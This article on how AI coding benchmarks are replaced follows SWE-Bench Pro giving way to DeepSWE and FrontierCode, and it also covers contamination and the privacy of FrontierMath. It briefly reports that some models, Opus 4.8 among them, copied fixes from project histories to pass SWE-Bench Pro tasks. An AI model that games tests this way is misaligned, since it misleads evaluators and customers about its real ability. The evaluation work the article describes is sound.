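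### How a coding index changed its own results

In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories, and replaced it with DeepSWE. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE has 113 problems in five programming languages, drawn from private code to reduce the risk of contamination.

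The Decoder reports that the switch from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE raised the index score of OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76. The rise seems to come from the new test rather than from any change in the agent. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro. If the index weights its three tests equally and the other two scores stayed the same, replacing that 31 with a DeepSWE score of about 64 would raise the average by 11 points.

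Codex also overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73 on the new index. Claude Code must have scored above Codex's 65 on the old index, so it gained less than 8 points. Because the two systems' scores changed by different amounts, no single correction could convert old index scores into new ones. Bridging models sometimes disagree for the same reason.

The new ranking may be fairer. Cursor had caught Opus 4.8 copying many fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, and the GPT models' scores generally fell less than Opus 4.8's when Cursor blocked access to answers on a related test. But DeepSWE also uses different tasks and shorter prompts, so the change in ranking doesn't show how much copying had distorted the old one.

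DeepSWE lasted only until October, when FrontierCode replaced it. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of the index between May and November 2026, and none of the three original tests remains unchanged. Some revisions changed only the grading. In July, for example, the test of questions about existing code stopped giving partial credit, so an answer now must meet every criterion to count.

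### How often to replace a test

Replacing tests often is well justified at the frontier, where a test can saturate or leak within months. Keeping SWE-Bench Pro for continuity would have kept rewarding agents for copying. A customer choosing an agent today needs the best current test and may not care whether its scores are comparable with last year's.

Replacing a benchmark makes it harder to tell whether agents are improving. A reader who saw Codex at 65 in May and 76 in June could easily have mistaken the rise for progress. Replacement also swaps a test with known faults for one whose faults nobody has found yet. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then less than five months later judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro to be broken.

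Running both tests for a while is usually the best compromise. METR retested older models when it expanded its task suite, so readers could see how much the new tasks alone changed the time horizons. The extra runs cost money, but a few systems spread across the range of ability are enough to roughly link the two sets of scores. The evaluator can then make decisions with the new test and keep the old one only for the historical record. If the old test is badly contaminated, ending the series is better than linking new scores to inflated ones.

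### Private tasks and outside scrutiny

Test makers can slow leaks by keeping tasks private or by adding new ones regularly, but outsiders can't easily check tasks they haven't seen. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and has kept nearly all of it private, and the errors in 42% of its problems remained until June 2026. Privacy may have delayed their discovery. Publishing tasks lets outsiders look for errors but doesn't ensure that anyone will, and serious faults have also lasted a long time in public tests. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but didn't publish its own large audit of it until February 2026.

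A private test can also be less private than readers assume. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to every non-public problem in Tiers 1–3 of the old version, with solutions to 237 of the 290. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the second group had only 53 problems, so the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about −5 to 25 points. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's access helped the model or rule out a sizeable benefit. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

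Readers also learned about this arrangement late. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the organisation needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. The makers of any private test should say who paid for it and who can see the tasks and answers. They can also give independent auditors access under a confidentiality agreement, and publish tasks once they stop using them.

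Open problems avoid part of the trade-off. Epoch AI also tests models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which are public but had no solutions for models to memorise. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, all after the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested. Outsiders can check the published proofs and transcripts. But a solved problem is less useful for testing later models that may have seen the solution, and problems this hard can't distinguish between systems that solve none of them.

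The payment company can refresh its own test more easily, because its developers fix new bugs every week. Each quarter, it could replace 20 of its 80 tasks with recent ones and keep the other 60 so that it can compare results across versions. It should watch the kept tasks most closely, since every test run sends them to the vendor's servers again. If the agent improves on those 60 but not on the new ones, while the saved open-weight model scores about the same as before on both sets, the company should suspect that the old tasks have entered the vendor's training data.
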